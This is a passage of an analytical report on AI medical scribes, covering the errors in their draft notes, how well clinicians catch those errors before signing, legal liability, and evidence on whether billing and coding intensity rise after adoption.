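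These are judgements about what an error might do. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) point out in *AI Scribes* that researchers still need to compare patients' clinical outcomes with a scribe to those with other ways of taking notes.

Patients who need an interpreter may be at more risk than others. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, and 11 of the mistakes appeared in the first product's notes and 12 in the second's. Of the 10 mistakes that misreported the patient, the first product's notes included 8 and the second's included all 10. Of the 10 that misreported the doctor, they included only 3 and 2, presumably because the audio also included the doctor's original words. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably have written down the same false statements, so the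 scribe doesn't create this problem, but a bilingual scribe could have caught the mistakes, and these two missed more than half.

Inventing an examination or a piece of advice is more likely to cost the payer. In Saul Weiner and colleagues' study, 21 notes supported a higher visit level than the recording did, and 4 supported a lower one. The physicians' notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, and the recordings supported 23. Examinations have mattered less to the price of an office visit since the 2021 rule change, but other inventions could still raise a bill. The census found notes that described counselling nobody had given, and one that recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the patient still had to book it. If a coder billed for that electrocardiogram, the insurer would pay for a test that was never done, and the patient might never get it.

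Hospitals lose money when a draft leaves out a sign of how ill the patient was, such as the pneumonia patient's kidney injury. Such an omission can also endanger the patient. In Anderson and colleagues' simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, one scribe left out the patient's lethargy and another described the patient as alert. Either error would deprive the next doctor of a warning sign and a coder of evidence of severity.

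An omission that doesn't harm the patient can still harm the clinician who signs the note. A cardiologist in Brunner and colleagues' study asked a full list of questions about drug use, but the scribe left out the negative answers. A lawyer or auditor reading that note might assume the doctor never asked. An oncologist in the same study had the opposite complaint, that a note listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them.

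Suppose that a hospital tests two scribes and counts three kinds of error, with these invented results:

| Errors per 1,000 notes | Scribe X | Scribe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted symptoms | 30 | 15 |
| Invented examinations | 10 | 40 |
| Omitted signs of severity | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

By a simple count of errors, X and Y are equally good. If the harm to a reader is *a* for an omitted symptom, *b* for an invented examination and *c* for an omitted sign of severity, then the total harm is 30*a* + 10*b* + 20*c* for X and 15*a* + 40*b* + 5*c* for Y. Y is better whenever *a* + *c* is greater than 2*b*. A treating doctor who worries mostly about missed symptoms would choose Y, and so would a hospital's finance department, which cares about omitted signs of severity. An insurer would choose X. Using the simple count means weighting all three errors equally, which probably doesn't match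 what any of these readers wants.

Taylor and colleagues' scoring system also weights errors. Physicians looked for four kinds of error and rated each from 0 to 5 for severity. A draft started with 4 points and lost 0.2 for each point of severity. One fabrication with a risk of imminent harm (severity 5) therefore lowers the score by a full point. A draft with an omission and a fabrication, each of severity 2, and a misattributed remark of severity 1 loses the same amount, though most patients would much rather have this draft. The scale also defined severity as risk to "the patient, physician, or health system". One physician could therefore give a high rating to an omission that might cost the hospital money, while another ignored it because it couldn't hurt the patient.

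In the same survey, a doctor who had agreed to leave out the widow's drinking wouldn't mark its absence as an error, because an omission counted only if the physician would have included the information. But a draft that mentioned the drinking would probably get full marks too, since the survey asked about inaccurate statements and this one is true. A list of key facts like Anderson and colleagues' might well include alcohol, in which case a draft that left out her drinking, as she had asked, could lose marks.

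## Whether the signing clinician catches the errors

All five views of what a note should serve depend on the clinician to correct the draft before signing it, and regulators can depend on this too. According to *One note in three*, the clinician's review is why a scribe that summarises a consultation isn't considered a medical device in Great Britain. But the census counted errors in drafts, and its researchers say the obvious next step is to study which errors clinicians catch before signing. For now, the evidence on what clinicians catch comes from counts of edits and from experiments with other kinds of AI output.

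### Seeing an error and remembering a gap

Suppose the doctor who saw the woman with diabetes opens the draft after seeing six more patients. The doctor can question an invented aspirin allergy because it is on the screen, but if the draft leaves out the skipped tablets, she has to remember them on her own.

Some invented details are nearly as hard to catch as omissions. "No ankle swelling" looks like a routine finding, and a doctor who examines ankles all day may not remember whether she examined this patient's. Sarah Matt, a practising physician quoted in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026), says that errors get caught when they look wrong and signed when they look right.

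Reviewers miss many omissions even when they don't have to rely on memory. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who checked AI-written medical summaries with the source text in view found 50.4% of the omissions, a preliminary result from 75 reviews. A doctor signing a visit note was present at the visit, but she usually has no time to reread the transcript.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafted replies to patients' messages and asked primary care doctors to review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. This suggests that omissions may be about as easy to catch as other errors, but a doctor answering a message has the patient's question in writing and can find a missing answer by rereading it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how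 attentively doctors read AI drafts than of what they forget after a visit.

Message drafts also go wrong for different reasons than notes by AI scribes, which work from the audio of the visit. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations found that AI replies often missed the clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

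### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment on mammograms as the clearest measurement of it in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

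Doctors resisted bad advice better in a more recent experiment, unless a citation seemed to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with citations and decide whether to change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported the model, and in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

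The second result suggests a risk in linking each sentence of a note to the recording. In the thumb splint case, a link from "splint applied" to the moment when the doctor proposed the splint would look like good support. The doctor would have to keep listening to hear that she later withdrew the idea.

Neither experiment involved notes. A doctor checking a note has an advantage over these readers, who had to judge a difficult image or question, because she is checking facts she knew a few hours earlier. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer before they saw the model's, whereas a doctor with a scribe usually sees the draft first.

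Doctors may also trust a scribe more as they use it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked whether he would be fully attentive to a scribe's fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones, and told Medical Economics, "If I'm human, the answer is no." Delegates at a British regulator's workshop raised the same problem. This loss of attention could cancel much of the benefit of a more accurate scribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scribe makes 20 errors per 100 notes and doctors catch 80% of them, leaving four. If a newer version makes only five errors but doctors now catch 40%, three remain in the signed notes, only one fewer than before.

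### What clinicians change

Clinicians edit their drafts, and some edit heavily. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* classed 175 of 207 clinicians as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors, who probably restructured whole drafts.

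In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, emergency doctors reviewing 248 drafts added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. In at least half of the notes they deleted nothing. They were filling gaps, though some of the added words may have described things that nobody said aloud and the scribe couldn't have known.

None of these figures measures how many errors clinicians catch. Changing "continue tacrolimus" to "stop tacrolimus" alters one word, or 0.25% of a 400-word note, while pasting in a standard paragraph about diet alters far more and may correct nothing. *KnowBench* (2026), which proposes scoring clinical AI by how much of each draft clinicians accept, names automation bias as the main thing that could distort that score. The unedited notes at Davis aren't alarming by themselves, since physicians there found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they formally assessed.

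Heavy editing doesn't guarantee a better note either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviewed actors playing patients and wrote notes for a doctor to approve. The doctors often edited the notes, in many cases to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. These doctors hadn't taken part in the interviews, though, so they couldn't check the notes against their own memory.

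*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's errors may be harder to spot, because its sentences rarely look odd on the page, as misheard words often do. Clinicians do catch some of these errors. In interviews at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they described drafts that gave a patient a spouse's transplant history, or included another patient's chemotherapy order that a nurse had come in to discuss. But interviews can't show how many such errors the clinicians missed.

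The published research seems to lack two important measurements: how the same clinicians' editing changes over months of use, and how many of a scribe's errors remain in signed notes. Editing could fall because doctors were paying less attention, because the scribe had improved, or because doctors had learned how to speak to it. At Davis, about 5% of drafts contained an error that the physician considered a serious risk if uncorrected. If doctors caught half of these errors in ordinary use, a doctor with 20 visits a day would sign a note containing one about every two days. They may well catch more than half, because these errors matter most and the Davis physicians recognised them when asked to look.

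### The time a careful check would take

Shryock reports that in the five-centre comparison, doctors with scribes spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients than doctors without them. With 20 visits in those eight hours, the saving is 48 seconds per visit. That figure already includes the time doctors normally spend checking notes, so another 48 seconds of checking per visit would eliminate the saving.

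Reading the emergency department's 248 drafts once would take an estimated 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. Their median length was only 168 words. At the same speed, about 240 words a minute, the typical commercial draft in Anderson and colleagues' test would take about two minutes. Editing takes longer, and *For the record* gives a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. Nabla users in the UCLA trial spent less time than that on the average note in total, 3 minutes 49 seconds, although their average includes visits without the scribe.

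If doctors now spend one minute reviewing each draft, spending 4.5 minutes instead would add 70 minutes over 20 visits and turn the 16-minute saving into a 54-minute loss. Even then, they would be relying on memory to notice omissions. Checking a draft against the transcript of a 15-minute visit would mean reading roughly 2,250 words (at 150 spoken words a minute), which takes more than nine minutes. A hospital probably can't deliver both a large time saving and a thorough review.

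Hospitals could focus the checking where it is most useful. *One note in three* recommends reading closely for allergies and medicines, examinations that couldn't have happened, diagnoses the doctor stated aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. Software can also point to likely omissions. When Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians such flags, the share of omissions they found themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and the reviews took no longer. The team also reports 79.0% with the tool, but that figure apparently includes omissions that the software displayed and the clinician didn't report. The flags also add reading, an average of 15 sentences per conversation in one test set. A doctor who trusts them may pay less attention to everything else.

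### A signature on the note, and a bill the doctor hasn't seen

Most physicians don't see the final billing codes, as Dashevsky points out, so even a doctor who reviews the note perfectly doesn't review the bill. The woman's doctor could read "eGFR 55, repeat", agree with it and sign, and coding software could then turn the low result into "diabetes with chronic kidney disease" without the doctor knowing. In the Irvine interviews, 25 of 30 clinicians described changing drafts to meet coding, legal or evidentiary standards, but they were editing the text, which can be correct and still get the wrong code.

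If an error in a signed note harms a patient, the physician who signed it is liable in nearly every scenario, according to Shryock. Legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the physician in charge responsible for errors she could have caught. Her signature counts as a statement that she reviewed the note. The error alone isn't malpractice, since a patient generally has to prove that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused an injury. The hospital that employs the physician may also be liable. Scribe vendors usually limit their own liability by contract.

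The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not ordinary carelessness, so Dashevsky overstates the danger when he writes that the Act treats negligent overcoding like intentional fraud. It would be hard to accuse a doctor of knowing that a code was false if she never saw it. She would be in a weaker position if she had signed notes unread for months after warnings that the scribe was inventing examinations.

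In 2026, lawyers have mostly advised clinicians to read the note. Dan Silverboard, a health care attorney at Holland & Knight, told Medical Economics that the key risks are approving a note without checking it against the visit and signing off on whatever an AI program recommends. Clicking a box marked "note reviewed" may not help much, because lawyers increasingly regard the click as weak evidence of review. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician read a note before signing it.

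No court seems to have considered these arguments in a case about an AI scribe's error. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice disputes can take years to surface, and they can be settled privately. The patients' lawsuits against Sharp and other health systems concern consent to the recording, and the Aetna and Kaiser settlements were not based on the use of scribes.

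### Notes that doctors write from memory

Defenders of AI scribes point out that before AI drafts, doctors also wrote notes late and from memory, and nobody checked those notes against a recording. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one, and missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the British notes. AI models made the comparisons using a strict standard, since a doctor may reasonably leave out some of what a patient says. Still, the result agrees with the older studies that used hidden recorders and observers.

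A draft can also help the doctor remember. If the scribe includes the skipped tablets, she only has to recognise that the fact is true, when she might otherwise have forgotten it. So a scribe could reduce omissions overall even if doctors are bad at spotting the ones it makes. But writing a note from scratch makes the doctor go back over the visit, and she can sign a fluent draft without thinking about the visit at all.

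Defenders of AI scribes are right that the relevant comparison is with the notes doctors would otherwise have signed. To make that comparison, researchers would have to record visits with doctors who use a scribe and doctors who don't, then check both groups' signed notes against the recordings by the same standard. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison can't substitute for such a study, because its clinicians didn't have to rely on memory.

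## Why billing rises after adoption

Clinics and hospitals tend to bill more after they adopt AI documentation tools, and both sides of the payment dispute seem to accept this in private. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies and investment firms. Its director, Caroline Pearson, said afterwards that providers, insurers and investors had all said that scribes clearly increase coding intensity, according to *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026). Their agreement does not establish whether the additional codes are correct.

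Suppose the practice that treats the woman with diabetes adopts a scribe, and a year later its claims list twice as many patients with chronic kidney disease. There are three possible explanations, each with different predictions. The patients may be sicker. Her eGFR, for example, may have stayed under 60 for three months, so that she now has the disease. Or the practice may be recording illness more fully, because the software picked up patients whose low results had gone uncoded for years. The third explanation is inflation, meaning that the claims now include diagnoses the facts don't support, such as kidney disease after one low result.

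| | Sicker patients | Fuller capture | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When codes rise | Gradually, with or without the software | After adoption | After adoption |
| Where they rise most | Wherever patients are ageing or getting sicker | Where clinicians used to record least | Where an extra code pays most |
| Treatment | Rises too | Changes little | Changes little |
| Codes checked against recordings and test results | Supported | Supported, with fewer missing than before | More of them unsupported |

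All three explanations could be true of the same practice. Most researchers have used insurance claims, which show when and where codes rose and whether some treatments rose with them, but not whether a recording or a test result supports a code. If codes rise and treatment doesn't, that is evidence against the explanation that patients are sicker, but it doesn't help researchers choose between the other two.

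Revenue can also rise without any change in coding, if clinicians see more patients. Bobby DuPre, chief medical information officer for the clinics of FMOL Health in Louisiana, gave Trang this as one of three reasons why scribes raise billing. Another was that exhausted doctors used to write only enough for a level 3 visit, even when they had done more. The third was that the software may prompt doctors, for example by pointing out that they discussed a urinary infection but didn't list it as a diagnosis, and offering to add it.

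Health economist Hannah Neprash describes another way AI scribes could raise billing in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. A preventive visit could become a problem-based one because the patient mentioned a problem and the scribe documented it. The patient might learn of the change only from a higher bill than she expected.

### Scribes and software that searches charts

Two kinds of software could be raising the codes, and several studies mix them. An ambient scribe works mainly from what people say. Chart-searching software, which vendors sell as coding AI, searches notes, test results and problem lists and proposes diagnoses that nobody has coded. If the woman's doctor never mentions the eGFR of 55, a scribe that works only from the conversation can't write about it, but chart-searching software can still find the number and suggest kidney disease.

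A developer deciding how to reward a scribe should consider what adds the billing codes. If a separate program adds them after the doctor signs, retraining the scribe to write more cautious notes may hardly change the bill.

Researchers have mostly studied scribes in outpatient clinics, where conversation makes up much of the visit and the visit's level sets the price. For hospital stays, extra payment often depends on a secondary diagnosis, which may rest on a blood test. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) lists vendors' announcements about scribes separately from those about coding AI, but its claims data can't show which kind of tool a hospital used, if either. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, again credited both kinds of tool together in a September 2026 follow-up, as Niasse (2026)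 reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The hospital studies are therefore weak evidence about scribes in particular.

### The San Francisco study

The most informative clinic study comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits with 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. During the study, 698 of the physicians got access to one of two commercial scribes.

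The team used difference-in-differences, which measures how much adopters' billing changed after they got the scribe and subtracts the change among colleagues without one over the same weeks. If adopters' billing rose by 0.10 units per visit and their colleagues' by 0.06 (invented figures), the scribe's estimated effect is 0.04. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the physicians, as well as anything that affected everybody at once, such as a new coding rule.

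After adoption, physicians billed 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs) per visit than the comparison predicted (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07). They billed 1.81 more RVUs per week (0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients per week (0.05 to 1.56). Holmgren and colleagues estimate that the additional weekly RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates.

The change per visit is small. Moving a returning patient's visit from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.62 work units, so moving one visit in 15 up a level would produce an average gain of about 0.04. The study counted total RVUs, and if these include the units for practice costs, even fewer visits would have to move.

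Most of the weekly gain probably came from the extra visits. If each one brought 1.92 units, the work value of a level 4 visit with a returning patient, the 0.80 extra visits account for 1.54 of the 1.81 units gained, or 85%. If they were level 3 visits at 1.30 units, they account for 1.04, or 57%. As a rough check, the study's totals imply about ten visits per physician per week, so an extra 0.04 units per visit would add 0.4 units, less than a quarter of the gain. But the interval for extra visits is so wide that they could explain almost none of the gain or all of it.

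Sicker patients are unlikely to explain the remainder, because Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for each patient's Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score based on serious illnesses, over the year before the visit. The adjustment may even hide part of the effect. If scribes lead doctors to record more illnesses, patients' scores rise, and the adjustment would count some of the extra billing as the result of sicker patients.

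Insurers didn't deny a larger share of adopters' claims. This would be expected if the notes recorded more of the care actually given, but also if they overstated that care and insurers paid without reading them. The study ended six months before Cigna began lowering visit levels automatically, so it can't show how insurers treated adopters' claims once they had become more suspicious.

Adopters also volunteered, and a physician who was about to expand her clinic might have asked for a scribe for that reason. Adopters' billing had followed the same trend as their colleagues' before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. Holmgren and colleagues call for randomised studies, and for research into whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, accurate coding or upcoding.

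### Five centres

The five-centre comparison that found a saving of 16 minutes of documentation time also looked at revenue. It followed more than 1,800 clinicians with AI scribes and 6,770 without at the same institutions for over two years. Those with scribes saw 0.5 more patients a week, and the additional visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. That works out to about 2.2 extra visits a month at about $77 each. This is a plausible price for an ordinary office visit, so the extra visits could account for the added revenue without any change in coding.

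Only 32% of users had the scribe on for more than half their visits, so heavier use might have a bigger effect. The study also isn't fully independent of the San Francisco one, because UCSF researchers co-led it and several people worked on both.

The randomised trials at UCLA and UW Health were designed mainly to study time and wellbeing, and their results don't establish why bills rise. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review, cites a study by Moura and colleagues in which "financial productivity" rose by 12.1% within 50 days. The service in that study combined generative AI with remote human scribes, so the gain doesn't show what the software does alone.

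### Six systems and a change of rules

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* is broader but has no comparison group. It tracked the share of office visits billed at level 4 or 5 from 2018 to 2024 at six health systems that had publicly announced they were using ambient scribes.

| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
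|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The increases are large, but the period began years before most doctors had a scribe, and the coding rules were revised partway through it, in 2021. In Trilliant Health's own earlier analysis of US physician offices, the share of returning-patient visits coded as level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, an average of 1.3 percentage points a year. In the six systems, levels 4 and 5 together rose by between 1.2 and 2.0 points a year. The measures aren't identical, and some of those offices presumably had scribes by 2023. Even so, most of the increase at the six systems seems to have occurred nearly everywhere.

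The pattern is only loosely consistent with patients being sicker. Among returning patients, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose most between 2021 and 2024 for main diagnoses classed as "factors influencing health status", from 46.6% to 62.9%. That chapter of the diagnosis list covers reasons for a visit other than a current illness, such as check-ups and follow-up after treatment. For skin diseases, the share rose by only about two percentage points.

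Codes at unrelated hospitals could all drift upwards without a conspiracy, because the hospitals respond to the same prices and most of them buy from the same few vendors. This weakens Trilliant Health's argument that fraud is unlikely because it would need something like a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. Its suggestion that auditors should compare the codes with the scribes' recordings is more useful, though many hospitals delete the recordings.

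### Where the $1,004 a month comes from

The most quoted figure of 2026 comes from a vendor's customer, though it looks like independent evidence. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), the April report on Pearson's roundtable, describes a hospital group that adopted a scribe in its clinics and emergency departments. Among returning patients, level 5 visits increased by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%, and revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. The footnote cites a document by KLAS Research, a healthcare research firm, on results from customers of Suki, which sells the scribe.

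In October the institute published a broader report on AI in healthcare. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) repeats the report's 5%, 7% and $1,004 figures and refers to "inflationary upcoding". *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) also leads with the $1,004. Neither article adds data from a second hospital group, and the $1,004 figure does not show whether the extra codes were wrong.

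The table sets it beside the other estimates, all converted to dollars per clinician per month.

| Where | Extra revenue | Compared with clinicians without a scribe? |
|---|---|---|
| Five centres | $167 | Yes |
| UCSF | $254 | Yes |
| FMOL Health, using Suki | $862 | No comparison reported |
| Hospital group in the Peterson report, using Suki | $1,004 | No comparison reported |

The two studies with a comparison group give by far the smallest figures. Part of the gap may be real, since the UCSF estimate uses Medicare's rates and private insurers often pay more, and clinicians at FMOL may use their scribe more often. But a before-and-after figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Trang reports that clinicians at FMOL saw 22% more patients after they started using Suki. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts told her that its cost per visit had risen 30% since 2021,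 probably because of AI tools, but that period includes years when few doctors had them.

The roundtable also provides some evidence. Insurers there said that coding intensity rose as soon as a provider switched the tools on, which sicker patients can't explain. But insurers have an interest in saying so, and the institute acknowledges that claims data don't yet show the full effect because of reporting lags. At UCSF, adopters' RVUs increased over time, which looks more like doctors gradually changing how they work than an immediate jump.

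The institute also calls any rise in spending "inflationary," even when it comes from accurate codes. The rise costs an insurer the same whether the diagnoses behind it are true or false, but these are different problems for anyone deciding what a scribe should write.

### Anaemia after childbirth

Most of the numbers on hospital stays come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. In its March 2026 analysis, Wennberg and colleagues used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from participating plans with about 62 million members. They counted a stay as complex if its diagnosis-related group (DRG) indicated a complication or a coexisting illness. At the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, the complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues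 attribute 1.8 percentage points of that, about a fifth, to coding.

The researchers picked the first group for its growth, so it was bound to show growth. Some of that growth could be chance. A hospital needed only 500 admissions over the three years to be included, or about 42 a quarter. If half of such a hospital's stays are truly complex, luck alone will move its share by 11 points or more between two given quarters about a third of the time. But if the whole increase were luck, it should be concentrated in the quarters the researchers used to pick the hospitals. The group's share rose in ten of the eleven steps from one quarter to the next, so much of the rise is probably real.

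The main example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. Wennberg and colleagues split hospitals into two groups, those where the share of maternity stays with this code had grown by more than 30% and the rest.

| Hospitals | Anaemia code, 2022 | Anaemia code, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

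It is hard to believe that the number of women bleeding badly tripled at the high-growth hospitals but didn't change at the others. The transfusion figures support this doubt, but less strongly than the analysis suggests, because transfusions at the high-growth hospitals did rise by half. Doctors also treat milder anaemia with iron or just monitor it, as the hospitals' defenders point out, and the analysis didn't count either response.

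More complete coding explains the first part of the increase well. The high-growth hospitals started at 4.0%, compared with 7.9% at the others, so they may have been leaving out cases that other hospitals routinely coded. The transfusion data support this, because these hospitals seem to have been coding mainly the more serious cases. If every woman who had a transfusion also had the code, 20% of the coded women at these hospitals received blood in 2022, compared with 14% elsewhere.

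But the high-growth hospitals passed the others' rate of 8.2% and reached 12.3%, so catching up explains only about half of their increase. By then, only 10% of the women they coded with the diagnosis received blood, compared with 13% elsewhere, so they were coding milder cases than their peers. Either the other hospitals were still missing many mild cases, or the high-growth ones had begun to code women who didn't have the condition. The first is possible, because RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that documentation specialists who review maternity stays often see this diagnosis, especially after a caesarean.

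An audit by one Blue Cross plan gives some reason to suspect the second. It looked at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country, where use of the code in maternity stays had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, about 19% of the system's maternity patients had a code they shouldn't have had, and at most 4.7% had a valid diagnosis. That upper limit is still above the 2.9% coded in 2022, so even this system may have been undercoding before.

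This audit provides the strongest evidence of inflation in any of the billing studies, but it covers one hospital system. The health plan ran the audit with its own obstetrician and would save money by rejecting the codes. The published account gives neither the number of cases nor the criteria. The hospital system was also an extreme outlier, so the audit is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals. Nobody reported whether the system used AI.

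### Growth before the tools

Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI use from national surveys and from press releases by vendors and health systems, without observing it at the hospitals whose codes rose. In one autumn 2024 survey, 60% of the 43 respondents were testing or using ambient listening and 45% were testing or using autonomous coding. The argument that AI caused the rise therefore depends on timing, which doesn't fit very well.

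The analysis treats 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, and 2024 onwards as the period when early adopters used the tools. If the tools drove the growth, it should have sped up after 2023. The table shows how each group's actual growth compares with what it would have been had its average pace from before 2024 continued.

| Complex share of stays | Spring 2022 | End of 2023 | Early 2025, at the earlier pace | Early 2025, actual |
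|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth of hospitals with the largest increases | 46.8% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| All others | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

More than half of the first group's increase came before 2024, and the increase did not speed up in either group afterwards. These figures alone show no sign that a new technology arrived during the period. The tools may still have had an effect, since some hospitals may have had them earlier than the surveys suggest, and the earlier trend might have ended without them.

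The trend began years before language models could write a usable note. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study that found that DRGs with major complications became more common and payments rose between 2012 and 2016, without a matching increase in how ill patients were. They also cite federal inspectors who found a sustained shift towards more expensive Medicare stays from 2014 to 2019. Trilliant Health cites a multistate analysis that estimated $14.6 billion in extra payments from inpatient upcoding in 2019. Human coders and documentation specialists produced these increases using older software.

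This history weakens insurers' claim that AI caused the recent rise in billing. It also casts doubt on the explanation that hospitals simply became more accurate, because codes rose for a decade without patients getting sicker. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that AI seems to be speeding up the pursuit of existing billing incentives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). He said many of the diagnoses are legitimate and had been missed, while others are real but make no difference to the patient's care.

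### From $2.3 billion to $942 million

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's March press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, estimated that about $663 million in spending on hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion in spending on outpatient care "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. HFMA's coverage of the release made the stronger claim that the coding tools "drove" $2.3 billion in spending. Wennberg and colleagues' report analyses only hospital stays, so it can't support the larger outpatient figure. Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) reasonably concludes that many questions remain unanswered.

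The September analysis put the extra cost of more complex hospital stays at $942 million over 2024 and 2025. About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for too much acid in the body rose by 33%. Diagnoses of anaemia also rose, without a rise in transfusions.

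The association says such diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI to find. This is plausible, and the woman's kidney result has the same weakness. It also points to chart-searching software more than to scribes, since scribes work from the recorded conversation, which is unlikely to include a patient's blood test results.

The $942 million is the difference from 2023, so it includes any growth that would have happened anyway. Judging by the March figures, that growth could be a large part of the total. The total can't be added to the $663 million because the two estimates overlap in time and use different baselines. Spread over the more than 100 million people Blue Cross companies insure, the $942 million comes to less than $5 per person per year.

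The association's experts make more cautious claims than those in its headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that the AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. She allowed for some correct coding but thought technology-enabled upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

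Her question challenges the AHA's explanation, an ageing population, because ageing should affect both hospitals about equally. But a hospital could also diverge from its neighbour because it used to record less, as the maternity hospitals did at first. Bot Mutiny notes that the September release names no hospitals or vendors and doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was improper.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

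More claims data won't show whether billing rises because notes record more of the care given or because they overstate it. Researchers would have to find out what happened in each visit and compare it with the bill, at clinics where access to the software was randomly assigned.

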